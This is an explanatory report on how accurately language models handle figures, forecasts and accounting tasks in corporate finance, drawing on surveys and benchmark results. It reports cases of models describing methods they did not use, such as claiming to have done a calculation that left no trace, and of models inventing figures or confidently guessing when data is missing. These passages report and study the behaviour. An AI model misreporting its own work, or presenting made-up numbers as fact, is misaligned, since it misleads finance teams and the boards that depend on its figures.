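# Language models in corporate finance: how reliable their figures, forecasts and advice are, and when a person must check them

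## What do finance teams ask language models to do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text that answers a request by predicting what text is likely to follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Corporate finance staff now ask them to read accounts, explain why costs differ from plan, draft commentary, prepare forecasts and suggest how the company should use its money. Much of this work depends on numbers, and one wrong number can make an otherwise sensible page unreliable.

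### What a finance department produces

The chief financial officer (CFO) heads a team whose work repeats every month. At the month-end close, the team completes, reconciles and locks the company's accounts. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same money, such as the bank's statement and the company's own cash account, and explaining every difference. The close produces the monthly accounts, which compare income and costs with the budget, the plan the board approved before the year began. The difference between a budgeted amount and the actual amount is called a variance, and somebody has to explain each large variance in a sentence or two. The team also maintains a cash forecast, which estimates how much money the company will have in the bank over the coming weeks or months. It also writes board papers, which present the figures for a decision about, for example, a factory, a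 loan or an acquisition, and usually recommend what to do.

These documents mostly stay inside the company, although a lender may ask to see some of them. A listed company's annual report, however, is published after directors approve it and outside auditors give an opinion on the accounts in it. In the United States, the chief executive and the CFO also personally certify the periodic reports that a listed company files with the securities regulator. British boards are now expected to report on whether their material internal controls work, under a provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code that applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). An internal control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors in a company's operations or reporting.

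The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting and audit in the UK, also checks published accounts. It reviewed the reports of 248 entities in the year to March 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026), fourteen companies had to restate part of their accounts, and four of those corrections changed profit. Nobody outside the company checks a cash forecast in this way. An error in a forecast may cost the company more than an error in a published footnote, but usually only the finance team and the board can find it.

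### How a model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, treats "347" as a single token (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025). Given a request, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes a figure of £347,000 the same way it writes the words around it, but the source of the information behind the digits varies.

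Sometimes a model's answer comes only from patterns it picked up in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation rests on a comparison between writing an answer and judging one. Take a list of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors picked at random, and ask a program to mark each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job, if one counts as valid every statement to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two error rates are tied together:

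error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last two terms are small in the cases that matter here. A person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities that ordinary training tends to keep low. If the facts follow no pattern and were not in the training text, the judge is wrong about half the time. Twice one half is one, so the writer is wrong nearly always. The problem is milder for facts that appeared only once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

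The result applies to a model after its first stage of training, on raw text. It does not mean that a model must invent answers, since one that always replied "I don't know" would never err. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

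A language model can't work out a company's freight bill for March from general patterns, just as it can't work out a stranger's birthday. The bill probably appears nowhere in the training text, and it is harder to guess than a birthday because it has far more than 364 plausible wrong answers. The form of the sentence is easy to learn, because thousands of published reports say that freight costs rose or fell by some percentage, to some amount in thousands, because of fuel prices or volumes. A model asked for the bill without any documents may decline, or it may write a fluent sentence around a hallucinated figure, which is a number it presents as fact but that its source does not contain or support. Even when the true figure is public, a model is more likely to get it wrong if it rarely appears in text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which false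 continuations became more probable than correct ones when the correct fact was rare or when texts expressed it inconsistently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some evidence on when a model declines to answer. It examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, and found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to say it has too little information. A familiar name suppresses the circuit. This is usually appropriate, since the model has learned a good deal about famous people. But the circuit can also be suppressed when the model recognizes a name and knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. A question about the unpublished accounts of a well-known company seems to fit this pattern, though the examples Anthropic reports are people's names, not financial records.

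Adding by predicting digits can cause errors because a language model writes the total from the left, whereas people add from the right and carry to the left. To add £345 and £456, the model must produce the first digit of the answer before the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that the models it tested in effect looked only one column ahead. In this sum the next column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which suggests no carry and a first digit of 7, but the units column sends a carry through the tens and the answer is £801. Longer lists of numbers made the problem worse. These results date from early 2025 and don't show that current models fail to add two three-digit numbers. Researchers have not settled how models add. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, whereas earlier work found a collection of rules of thumb. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps the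 internal states that go with right and wrong digits in longer sums.

For a finance team, the more useful finding may be that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is poor evidence of what it actually did. When Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the total while another determined its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

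A model can also copy a number from the documents that accompany the question. If the March ledger is part of the input and shows freight of £318,400, those digits become by far the most likely continuation of "freight costs were". This is much safer than recalling or guessing the figure, but the model can still pick the wrong row or month, drop a minus sign or read thousands as millions. It can also misread text that is in its input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten trials, although the correct answer is one.

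The model can instead hand the sum to other software. It writes a spreadsheet formula or a few lines of code, a program runs them, and the result comes back as text, which the model copies into its answer. *Enabling finance insight*, a study by the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ that surveyed 1,600 finance professionals, describes assistants that turn a plain-language request into a spreadsheet formula. It also describes agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as spreadsheets or accounting software. Some agents collect bank feeds and payroll files for the month-end close, remove duplicate records and flag anomalies. The software will do the arithmetic correctly every time, but it may add the wrong column, because the model wrote the formula by prediction.

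A reader cannot tell from a sentence such as "Freight rose 12% to £318,400" whether the model copied the amount, computed it or made it up, and some sentences mix all three. To find out, somebody has to do a tie-out, which means tracing the reported number back to its source record and confirming that the two agree.

### Context, and advice that depends on it

Context is the documents and data that a user gives the model along with the question. It may include ledgers, budgets, contracts or minutes of meetings. In a survey by ACCA and CA ANZ, 40% of respondents reported using more of this kind of internal text over the past two years. With context, a model can give a contextual recommendation, which is advice based on the company's own records, as well as general knowledge such as "companies short of cash often postpone investment".

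In an invented example, a manufacturer's CFO gives a model the ledger and the budget and asks whether the company should buy a £300,000 machine in November, as planned. The model reports that cash was £620,000 on 30 September, forecasts that it will fall to £150,000 by the end of December if the company buys the machine, and recommends waiting until February because the budget sets a minimum cash balance of £250,000.

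That short reply contains a reported fact, a forecast and a recommendation, and no single check works for all three. The £620,000 is the reported fact, and someone can find out today whether it is right by comparing it with the ledger and the bank statement.

No record can confirm the £150,000 forecast, because December has not happened yet. A reviewer can redo the subtraction and see that £620,000 less £300,000 for the machine leaves £320,000, so the forecast implies that other payments will exceed receipts by £170,000. The reviewer can then ask where the £170,000 comes from. Beyond that, the evidence for a forecast is how well the method that produced it has matched actual results over many forecasts, since a single hit or miss proves little.

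Checking the advice to wait requires still more information. Both figures could be sound and the advice still bad if the supplier is about to raise its price or the old machine is about to fail, and neither fact would appear in a ledger or a budget. The CFO has to know what information the model lacked, what the alternatives were (such as a lease or a short loan), and how willing the company is to fall below its minimum for a few weeks. Hindsight is of limited help, because the company will see the outcome of only one of the two choices.

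ACCA and CA ANZ divide the field slightly differently, into what happened, why it happened, what will happen and how to bring about a result. The additional category, why it happened, covers explanations of variances, which are among the most common things a finance team writes. These explanations combine reported facts with claims about causes, which are best checked separately. An explanation might report that freight came in £34,000 over budget and claim that fuel prices caused the overrun. Tying out the £34,000 does not support the claim about fuel prices, which needs the carriers' invoices or other evidence that separates price from volume.

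### What companies report using the tools for

The best recent evidence on published reporting is a survey that the FRC commissioned from Lancaster University. It ran from 17 February to 21 April 2026 and drew 103 responses. Of the 99 respondents who gave a definite answer about generative AI (the FRC's term for tools that use LLMs), 39% said their organisation had adopted it for corporate reporting, 31% said it was being piloted and 18% said it was being considered (charts in FRC, *AI in corporate reporting*, 2026). For comparison, 88% had adopted spreadsheets and word processors for this work and 68% a general ledger or similar core system.

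The 70 respondents whose organisations had adopted or were piloting the tools then said what they used them for. These are some of their answers:

| Current use in corporate reporting | Share of the 70 users |
|---|---|
| Drafting narrative sections | 61% |
| Copyediting narrative | 57% |
| Reporting trends and benchmarking | 56% |
| Cross-checking for consistency | 44% |
| Combining data sources | 39% |
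| Detecting errors or anomalies | 34% |
| Drafting accounting memos | 29% |
| Assessing materiality (whether an error could change a reader's decision) | 24% |
| Calculations for disclosures | 23% |

Finance teams use language models most for working with text and least for calculations. *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the regulator, the FRC, likewise describes use in the financial statements as limited. This may change, since 40% of the same 70 respondents planned to use the tools for disclosure calculations. Worry about errors partly explains the caution. Across the full sample, 48% said that output quality and hallucinations held back their use "very much", and another 37% said "moderately".

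The Lancaster team also interviewed 39 people, including preparers, advisers and auditors. The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* reports that by "drafting" they mostly meant producing first drafts, by rolling last year's text forward or describing a chart. Some called their own use "dabbling". Senior staff reported drafting with these tools significantly less often than junior staff did, and the FRC suspects that managers do not always know how a first draft was produced. If so, a survey in which two-thirds of respondents are senior managers or above will miss some of the use.

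Other features of the sample probably have the opposite effect. Lancaster University's *Lancaster-led research to explore use of artificial intelligence in corporate reporting* (2025) invited interested people and companies to come forward, and people interested in AI are more likely to accept. The sample is also small and tilted towards large British companies. Thirty respondents came from the FTSE 100 and 37 from the FTSE 250, the two indices of the largest companies on the London market. (The FRC's chart shows these as percentages, but the full set adds up to 103, so they are almost certainly counts.) Forty-four worked in the financial sector. Even a random sample of 99 would leave the 39% uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the 23% for calculations represents about sixteen people.

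The FRC asked only about corporate reporting, so its figures leave out budgets, cash forecasts and board papers, where recommendations are most likely to appear. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026) does cover budgeting. It reports a May and June 2026 survey of 200 North American finance chiefs at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of their finance functions, 51% used AI for routine office tasks such as emails and meeting transcripts, 44% for financial planning and budgeting, and 41% for analysing financial data. The survey counted AI of every kind, including older forecasting software that contains no language model, so the 44% is best read as an upper limit on the share using language models for planning. In a survey of 270 CFOs by the software vendor Datarails, described in ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* (2026),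 only 5% would give the board an AI-produced financial report that no person had reviewed.

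## How often do models get figures wrong when the source is in front of them?

A model given the right document must still find the number, match it to the right company and year, and sometimes calculate with it. The leading models of mid-2025 got 3% to 9% of answers wrong on the easiest task, copying one number from one annual report. Error rates were several times higher when an answer depended on several documents, and models from 2026 still have high error rates on such questions. These rates all come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Some reference answers are wrong, and some benchmarks count incomplete answers as failures, so a benchmark score rarely equals the share of figures a model got wrong.

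### Kinds of error

Most of the examples in the table come from two benchmarks built on American company filings. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) hid numbers in annual reports and had models recover them. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models questions about one or several filings. The missing-data example comes from *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which deleted necessary facts from finance exam questions. The wrong-sign example is invented.

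| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong period | A share of revenue was 70% in 2022 and 65% in 2023. The model swapped the two years. |
| Wrong entity | In a comparison of two companies, the model credited Cadiz with Houston's improved cash position. Cadiz's cash had fallen. |
| Wrong scale | The model wrote "$150" where the report had $150 million. |
| Wrong sign | The accounts show (£12,000), where brackets mean a loss. The model reports a profit of £12,000. |
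| Wrong formula | To price a 90% stake in a property venture, the model took 90% of the building's price and ignored the mortgage. |
| Invented value | The model failed to find current assets and current liabilities in a balance sheet, made up the ratio between them and so reversed the trend. |
| Answer despite missing data | The question no longer said how far a bond's yield would fall. The model chose 0.25 percentage points and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. |

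An invented value is usually the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search of the source will not find it. A figure from the wrong year or company does appear in the source, so a person who searches only for the digits will find them and miss the error. The check also has to include the table's row, column and heading.

### Recovering a hidden number

FAITH, which appeared in August 2025, is the most direct test of whether a model can read a figure from supplied accounts. Zhang and colleagues took the annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024 and kept the section where management discusses the year's results. They set aside the tables, each with its introductory sentence, and split the remaining text into sentences. They then drew ten sentences at random from each report and looked for amounts with units, such as percentages or millions of dollars.

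They then blanked out one amount at a time, so "Revenue rose by 8% in 2024" would become "Revenue rose by [blank] in 2024". The model received that sentence, the sentences on either side of it, all the tables (about 19 per report) and a hint about whether to look for a percentage or an amount. It had to write out its reasoning and then give the missing value. To score the answer, a program converted it and the original figure to plain digits, so that $1,230 million equals USD 1.23 billion. The program then rounded both to the precision of the less precise one and compared them, checking units such as dollars separately.

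The attraction of this method is that the company itself has supplied the right answer. It only works if the rest of the report really determines the hidden number, so three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged every gap, and Zhang and colleagues kept the ones that all three called answerable. That left 2,406 questions from 453 companies. They sorted these by the work each answer required, going by the reasoning of the models that had got it right. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the sixteen models:

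| Work required | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one cell | 1,606 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Compare one item across periods or categories | 635 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 40.9 |
| Calculate from two items | 135 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 77.8 | 53.3 |
| Calculate from three or more items, or in several steps | 10 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
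| All questions | 2,406 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 37.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that even the best models fail on 10% to 20% of multi-step calculations, the hardest class of question. That range rests on ten questions, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro got one wrong and Claude Sonnet 4 got two wrong. Nine right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A smaller set of 300 questions, which financial experts labelled by hand, contains eight more multi-step calculations. Gemini got six of those right, while Claude and GPT-4.1 got three each. Over both sets, Gemini answered 15 of 18 correctly, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six. The error rate for most leading models of that time was probably well above 20%, but 18 questions are too few to estimate it precisely.

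In FAITH, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6% across all the questions and got eight of the ten hardest, the multivariate calculations, right. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.3 70B with one right out of ten and Mistral Small 24B with none, scored near zero on those calculations. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), a later benchmark on spotting inconsistencies in financial statements, wrongly cites FAITH as evidence that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near zero on multivariate calculations.

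Two of Claude Sonnet 4's scores in FAITH's table are inconsistent. The table lists 82.6% on comparisons and 95.6% overall, but an overall score that high would require well above 90% on comparisons. One of the two figures is presumably a misprint. The four question classes also add up to 2,386 questions, 20 short of the full 2,406. The missing 20 are probably questions that no model got right, since those would have no correct reasoning to classify, and counting them as wrong reproduces the overall scores of Gemini and GPT-4.1.

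Some of the recorded errors are faults of the benchmark. In the hand-labelled set, the three judging models agreed that 287 gaps were answerable, but the experts rejected 11 of them (3.8%). If the same rate holds for the 2,406 main questions, about 90 of them have no answer in the supplied material. Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 106, so a good part of its recorded errors may come from unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the right number 97.8% of the time, and most of its recorded errors concern only the unit.

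The filter also makes the test easier. It would have discarded 24 of the 300 questions that the experts thought answerable, and Zhang and colleagues concede that these may be the hardest. The three models used to choose the questions were also tested.

A small error rate per figure matters when a document has many figures. If a model copies each figure correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a page with twenty figures will be entirely correct only 54% of the time.

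Scale errors were very common among the weaker models. Correcting only these errors would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. The better models more often failed by choosing the wrong calculation. For example, one report said that a fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought Mohawk Commons, a shopping centre in New York State, for $62.1 million. The number hidden from the models was what the fund paid for its interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly calculated it as 90% of $62.1 million, or $55.9 million.

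The correct answer required a table elsewhere in the report, which gave an ownership share of 18.1% and put the matching share of the mortgage at $7.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided $7.2 million by 18.1% to get the whole mortgage, about $39.7 million. It subtracted that from the price, which left $22.4 million for the owners to pay. 90% of that is $20.2 million, the figure in the report. The multiplication in the wrong answer was correct, so a calculator or spreadsheet formula would not have prevented the mistake.

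### Comparing companies and years

Finance teams often compare their company with a competitor or follow one item over several years. Fin-RATE, from February 2026, tests models on both tasks. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025 and cut them into passages of about 2,600 words. They prepared 2,500 questions that a single passage answers, 2,500 that compare companies in the same sector and year, and 2,500 that follow one company across years. The comparisons need 5.6 passages on average, and the multi-year questions need three.

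In the main test, the model received exactly the passages it needed. Three models then judged each answer against a reference answer. They marked it correct only if it was accurate and complete, and "partial" if it left out something important but contained no factual error. Many summaries report only the share marked correct, which mixes up the two kinds of shortfall. GPT-5, which also had web search, produced the most correct answers on the two harder tasks. Its results look like this, next to those of human experts:

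| Task | Correct | Incomplete but sound | Wrong | Wrong, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Several companies | 43.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% | 2.5% |
| One company over several years | 43.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 1.6% |

For a finance team, the column of wrong answers is more informative than the column of correct ones. What counts as complete depends on the reference answer, which a model (DeepSeek-V3.2) drafted and people then checked. Even the experts gave incomplete answers to 15% of the company comparisons. But they were rarely wrong, while GPT-5 was wrong on more than a quarter of those questions with the evidence in front of it. (GPT-5 was also one of the three judges, which would more likely flatter its score than hurt it.)

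On average across the 17 models, the share of correct answers was 18.6 percentage points lower for questions comparing companies than for questions about a single passage, and 14.35 points lower for questions across years. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, but the detailed results clearly support the order given here. Panda repeats the abstract's error, giving 18.6 points as the drop for questions across years. GPT-5's share of correct answers showed no such drop, but on the harder tasks it gave wrong answers more often, mostly in place of incomplete ones.

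Training a model specially for finance did not solve the problem. The finance model Fin-R1 had the best score on single passages, 57.5% correct, although slightly more of its answers were wrong than GPT-5's (17.8%). On company comparisons, it scored 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such models learn from single documents and fill in missing relations from familiar financial patterns.

### What the right passages repair

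A company's records are usually too long to attach to a question, so software searches them and passes a few passages to the model. An error can come from the search or from the model's answer. Fin-RATE separates the two by repeating its test with passages found by search. With 500 questions of each type and five passages per question, GPT-5 at best answered 26% of questions on single passages correctly, 11% of those comparing companies and 19% of those across years. With the right passages, it had scored about 43% on each type. The test with search left out questions that needed more than five passages, so relying on search may lower accuracy by more than these results show.

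Jiang and colleagues sort the search failures into three kinds: the search finds none of the needed passages, ranks them too low, or mixes them with irrelevant ones. The first kind was by far the most serious problem for company comparisons, where they put it at 75%. In 58% of the questions about several companies, the search missed evidence on at least one company, so the model compared one company's accounts with little or nothing from the other.

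The type of search also mattered. Searching for exact words found the right year 94% of the time, against 75% for searching by meaning, probably because a year is a distinctive word. Searching by meaning was better at covering several companies, but did so in only 24% of cases. Combining both searches by adding up their rankings usually made retrieval worse, because they returned almost no passages in common.

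*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark by the data company Databricks, has 133 questions on nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, about 89,000 pages with complicated tables and later revisions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. When given the bulletins, they averaged 34%, so about two-thirds of their answers were still wrong. Converting the pages into well-structured text first improved scores by a further 16% in relative terms, which suggests that some of the errors came from misreading the tables rather than poor reasoning.

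When models have the right passages, most of their remaining errors come from misusing them, such as by contradicting the evidence or confusing companies or years. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 invented content less often on company comparisons than on single passages, but contradicted the supplied evidence more often, reaching 1,980 cases in three runs of 2,500 questions. Across all 17 models, mix-ups between companies rose by nearly 4,000 cases. Wrong years were most frequent in questions that spanned several years. More material doesn't fix these errors and can make them more likely, because each additional filing brings another set of similar-looking numbers. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on all three tasks with web search than without it.

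For a variance explanation, this suggests giving the model only the ledger entries for the two months and cost centre in question. But none of these benchmarks tests that advice on internal accounts.

### When the figure is not there

Sometimes the documents do not contain the answer, and the model should say so. For example, someone might ask why freight was over budget in March when the carriers' invoices are missing from the input. FAITH excludes unanswerable questions by design, so it cannot measure how a model handles them.

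Dai and colleagues tested how language models handle finance questions that lack necessary information. They took 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese from preparation material for financial analysts and accountants, and made 842 altered versions by deleting a necessary assumption, such as the valuation method, the accounting standard or a limit in a loan contract. They report that performance falls consistently when assumptions are missing and that general-purpose models tend to guess.

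RealFin's scores only partly support this. On the English questions, GPT-5.2 dropped from 83.8% to 79.2% and DeepSeek-R1 from 76.5% to 72.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 78.4% to 89.1%. On the Chinese questions, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 10.5% to 84.6%, and something other than financial reasoning probably explains such a large jump. The bond example in the table above shows that a model may guess with confidence, but RealFin does not establish how often this happens.

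There is better evidence from outside finance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 20 collections of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Training models to reason at length, which usually helps with mathematics, made them 24% worse at declining, on average. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

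JurisTech (2026), which sells lending software to banks, ran a small test of newer models. The test had 15 general-knowledge questions with a correct option, followed by 15 science and 15 finance questions in which every option was wrong. JurisTech ran the set once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to be truthful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated "very good" both times. With the truthful instruction, GPT-5.4 rose from "fair" to "very good" and Claude Opus 4.7 from "bad" to "fair". MiMo V2.5 Pro stayed at "very bad", although it ranked second-best on a public measure of hallucination.

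JurisTech's summary grades the models in words, without error counts, and the models had no documents to consult. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model will invent a figure that is missing from a finance team's ledger. They are still a reason to include questions about missing data in any trial of a new tool, and to tell the model that "not in the documents" is an acceptable answer.

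### Do the older error rates still hold?

The models that score highest on FAITH are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published FAITH scores for 2026 models. Scores on OfficeQA Pro have clearly improved. None of the three models tested in March 2026 reached 50%, but OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reports 50% for GPT-5.5 in May. It also reports 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. The two figures probably come from different set-ups, because otherwise GPT-5.4 would have answered only 7% of the questions correctly. According to the site 4o4-ai, Databricks tested GPT-5.5 in two configurations, one of which gave the model the correct PDF and web search.

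Parsewise, a company that sells document-reading software, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% on the same questions. It also claims to have found better answers than the official ones for 15 of the 133 questions. If all 15 corrections are right, 11% of the answer key is wrong, and a model that read the bulletins perfectly would score only 89%. Even then, those errors would explain only a minority of Fable 5's misses. Parsewise has an interest in the claim, because the corrections raise its own score from 58.65% to 69.92%.

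Models scored lower again on new documents. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, from mid-2026, describes 90 questions on US government accounts from 1793 to 2024. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 37.5%, using their makers' own agent software. They again misread tables, took figures from the wrong period (often an original figure that a later report had revised) and mixed up which department or category a number covered.

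These questions are harder than most month-end queries. They need 6.7 documents on average, some pages are eighteenth-century scans, and the scoring allows no margin of error. The software around the model also makes a large difference to accuracy. The same four models averaged 52.8% with Databricks' product, which converts the pages to clean text beforehand. Databricks has a commercial interest in this result, but the comparison suggests that a buyer should test the whole system rather than rely on the model's name.

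Calculating from a formula is closer to ordinary finance work. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) tested models on calculating interest and payouts for fixed deposits, which are bank accounts that pay an agreed rate for a set term. Each model was given the complete formulas and rate tables. GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made recurring mistakes, such as picking the wrong row of the rate table or using the wrong number of days when a deposit ran across a leap year.

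The test is narrow, with 126 questions on one product, and its scoring also required answers to be in the right format. Parekh and colleagues were also promoting a rival system, in which a language model interprets the question and fixed programs do every calculation. That system got 95.5% of the calculations right, and they report that all three models did substantially worse. The comparison is weak evidence about current models that can write and run their own code, which is how many finance tools now work.

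The 3% to 9% error rate for copying a number out of one report probably overstates the error rate of the best models of late 2026, though nobody has shown by how much, especially as some of the errors came from faulty questions and missing units. There is no good reason yet to assume that the error rate has fallen to a few per cent for questions that span several documents, periods or companies, or that depend on detailed calculation rules.

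## Can models complete accounting and spreadsheet work without errors?

No model tested so far can reliably close a month's accounts. Copying figures correctly is a small part of the work, which also includes finding the right files, deciding how to treat each item, posting the entries and carrying the results forward. An error at any step can reach the final figures. On a set of difficult month-end tasks in July 2026, the best model met 56% of the marking criteria, but fewer than one in ten of its attempts were fully correct. Newer models score higher on a revised version of that test.

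### How errors build up

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get twenty steps in a row right 82% of the time. A team that closes the books every month also needs the model to complete the same task correctly each time. Under the same assumption, a model that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it eight times in a row only 17% of the time.

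Independence is only an approximation, partly because the average doesn't show differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at ten tasks. If it has an 80% chance on every attempt, its chance of solving a given task eight times running is about 17%. If it always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two, the average is still 80%, but it solves 80% of the tasks eight times running.

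Errors also affect each other. A model that misreads the rule for one invoice will probably misread it for the next ten, so its errors will cluster in fewer tasks than the formula predicts. An early error can make later figures wrong even if the model does every later step correctly. A reconciliation can expose an error before it affects later figures.

Errors spread easily in accounts because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. Suppose an agent records a £12,000 annual insurance bill entirely as a January cost instead of spreading it at £1,000 a month. January's profit is then £11,000 too low, each later month's profit is £1,000 too high, and the balance sheet stays wrong until December.

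In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers, had agents close a real software company's books month after month and compared the results with an accountant's. In this test, called AccountingBench, small errors accumulated. The trade press took the result as a sign that popular models were unsuited to accurate accounting, as in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. AccountingBench covered only one company and models that are now more than a year old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

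### Ten invented companies at month-end

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. The researchers work for Mercor, which supplies expert-written data for training and testing AI, and Ramp, which sells accounting software. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped them create ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end close with its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs.

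The test has 160 tasks, 16 per company. Of these, 61 are reconciliations, 28 are variance analyses and 26 are data-entry tasks. The other 45 involve supporting schedules and accruals (costs that belong to the month although the bill has not arrived). Each request is short, like one a manager might send, and usually names no files. The model has to find and read an average of 7.5 files, using tools for spreadsheets, documents, code and accounting software.

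An expert solved each task and wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria for marking it, 13.7 on average. One criterion might require a particular total, and another might require the answer to identify a wrongly classified cost. Nine models attempted every task eight times, which makes 11,520 attempts. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Criteria met | Single attempts fully correct | Tasks solved at least once in eight (Pass@8) | Tasks solved all eight times (Pass^8) |
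|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The share of criteria met gives partial credit and is averaged over three of the eight attempts. A reconciliation that meets eight of its ten criteria scores 80% on this measure and zero in the other columns. Pass@8 is also generous, because it requires only one perfect answer in eight attempts, even if nobody could identify that answer without redoing the work. Pass^8 comes closest to what a monthly routine requires. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6% represents about four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 5.2%, so its lead over the next two models is weak evidence that it is more reliable.

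The table also shows that repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. If Claude Fable 5 had a 9.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve 55% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and would almost never solve one all eight times. It actually solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9% every time, because its successes were concentrated in a minority of the tasks. None of the nine models produced a fully correct answer on 93 of the 160 tasks.

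Fable 5 succeeded in roughly 47% of its attempts at the tasks it could do (9.5% divided by 20.1%). A buyer may well see a perfect trial run and then find errors in the next month's work.

Some models also needed a larger budget than others. With a limit of $1 per task, Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria, compared with 55.2% with a limit of $50. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% at $1 and gained less than five points from the higher limit. Under the $50 limit, its attempts cost $5.25 on average, while Fable 5's cost $32.36. A company that sets a low spending limit may therefore get much worse work from a model than it would expect from the published score.

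### What the best models got wrong

Benchek and colleagues sampled 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. They worked out a list of failure types with accounting experts, and a language model then assigned one type to each attempt. (Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes this as categorising every failed run, but the analysis covered only the sample.)

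In 53 of the 74 failed attempts, the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly from it. Ten failures came from not finding information, eight from not following instructions and three from poor planning. No attempt was labelled as a wrong calculation or a misused tool, though both labels were available. Each attempt got only one label, for its main problem, so smaller arithmetic slips may have gone unrecorded.

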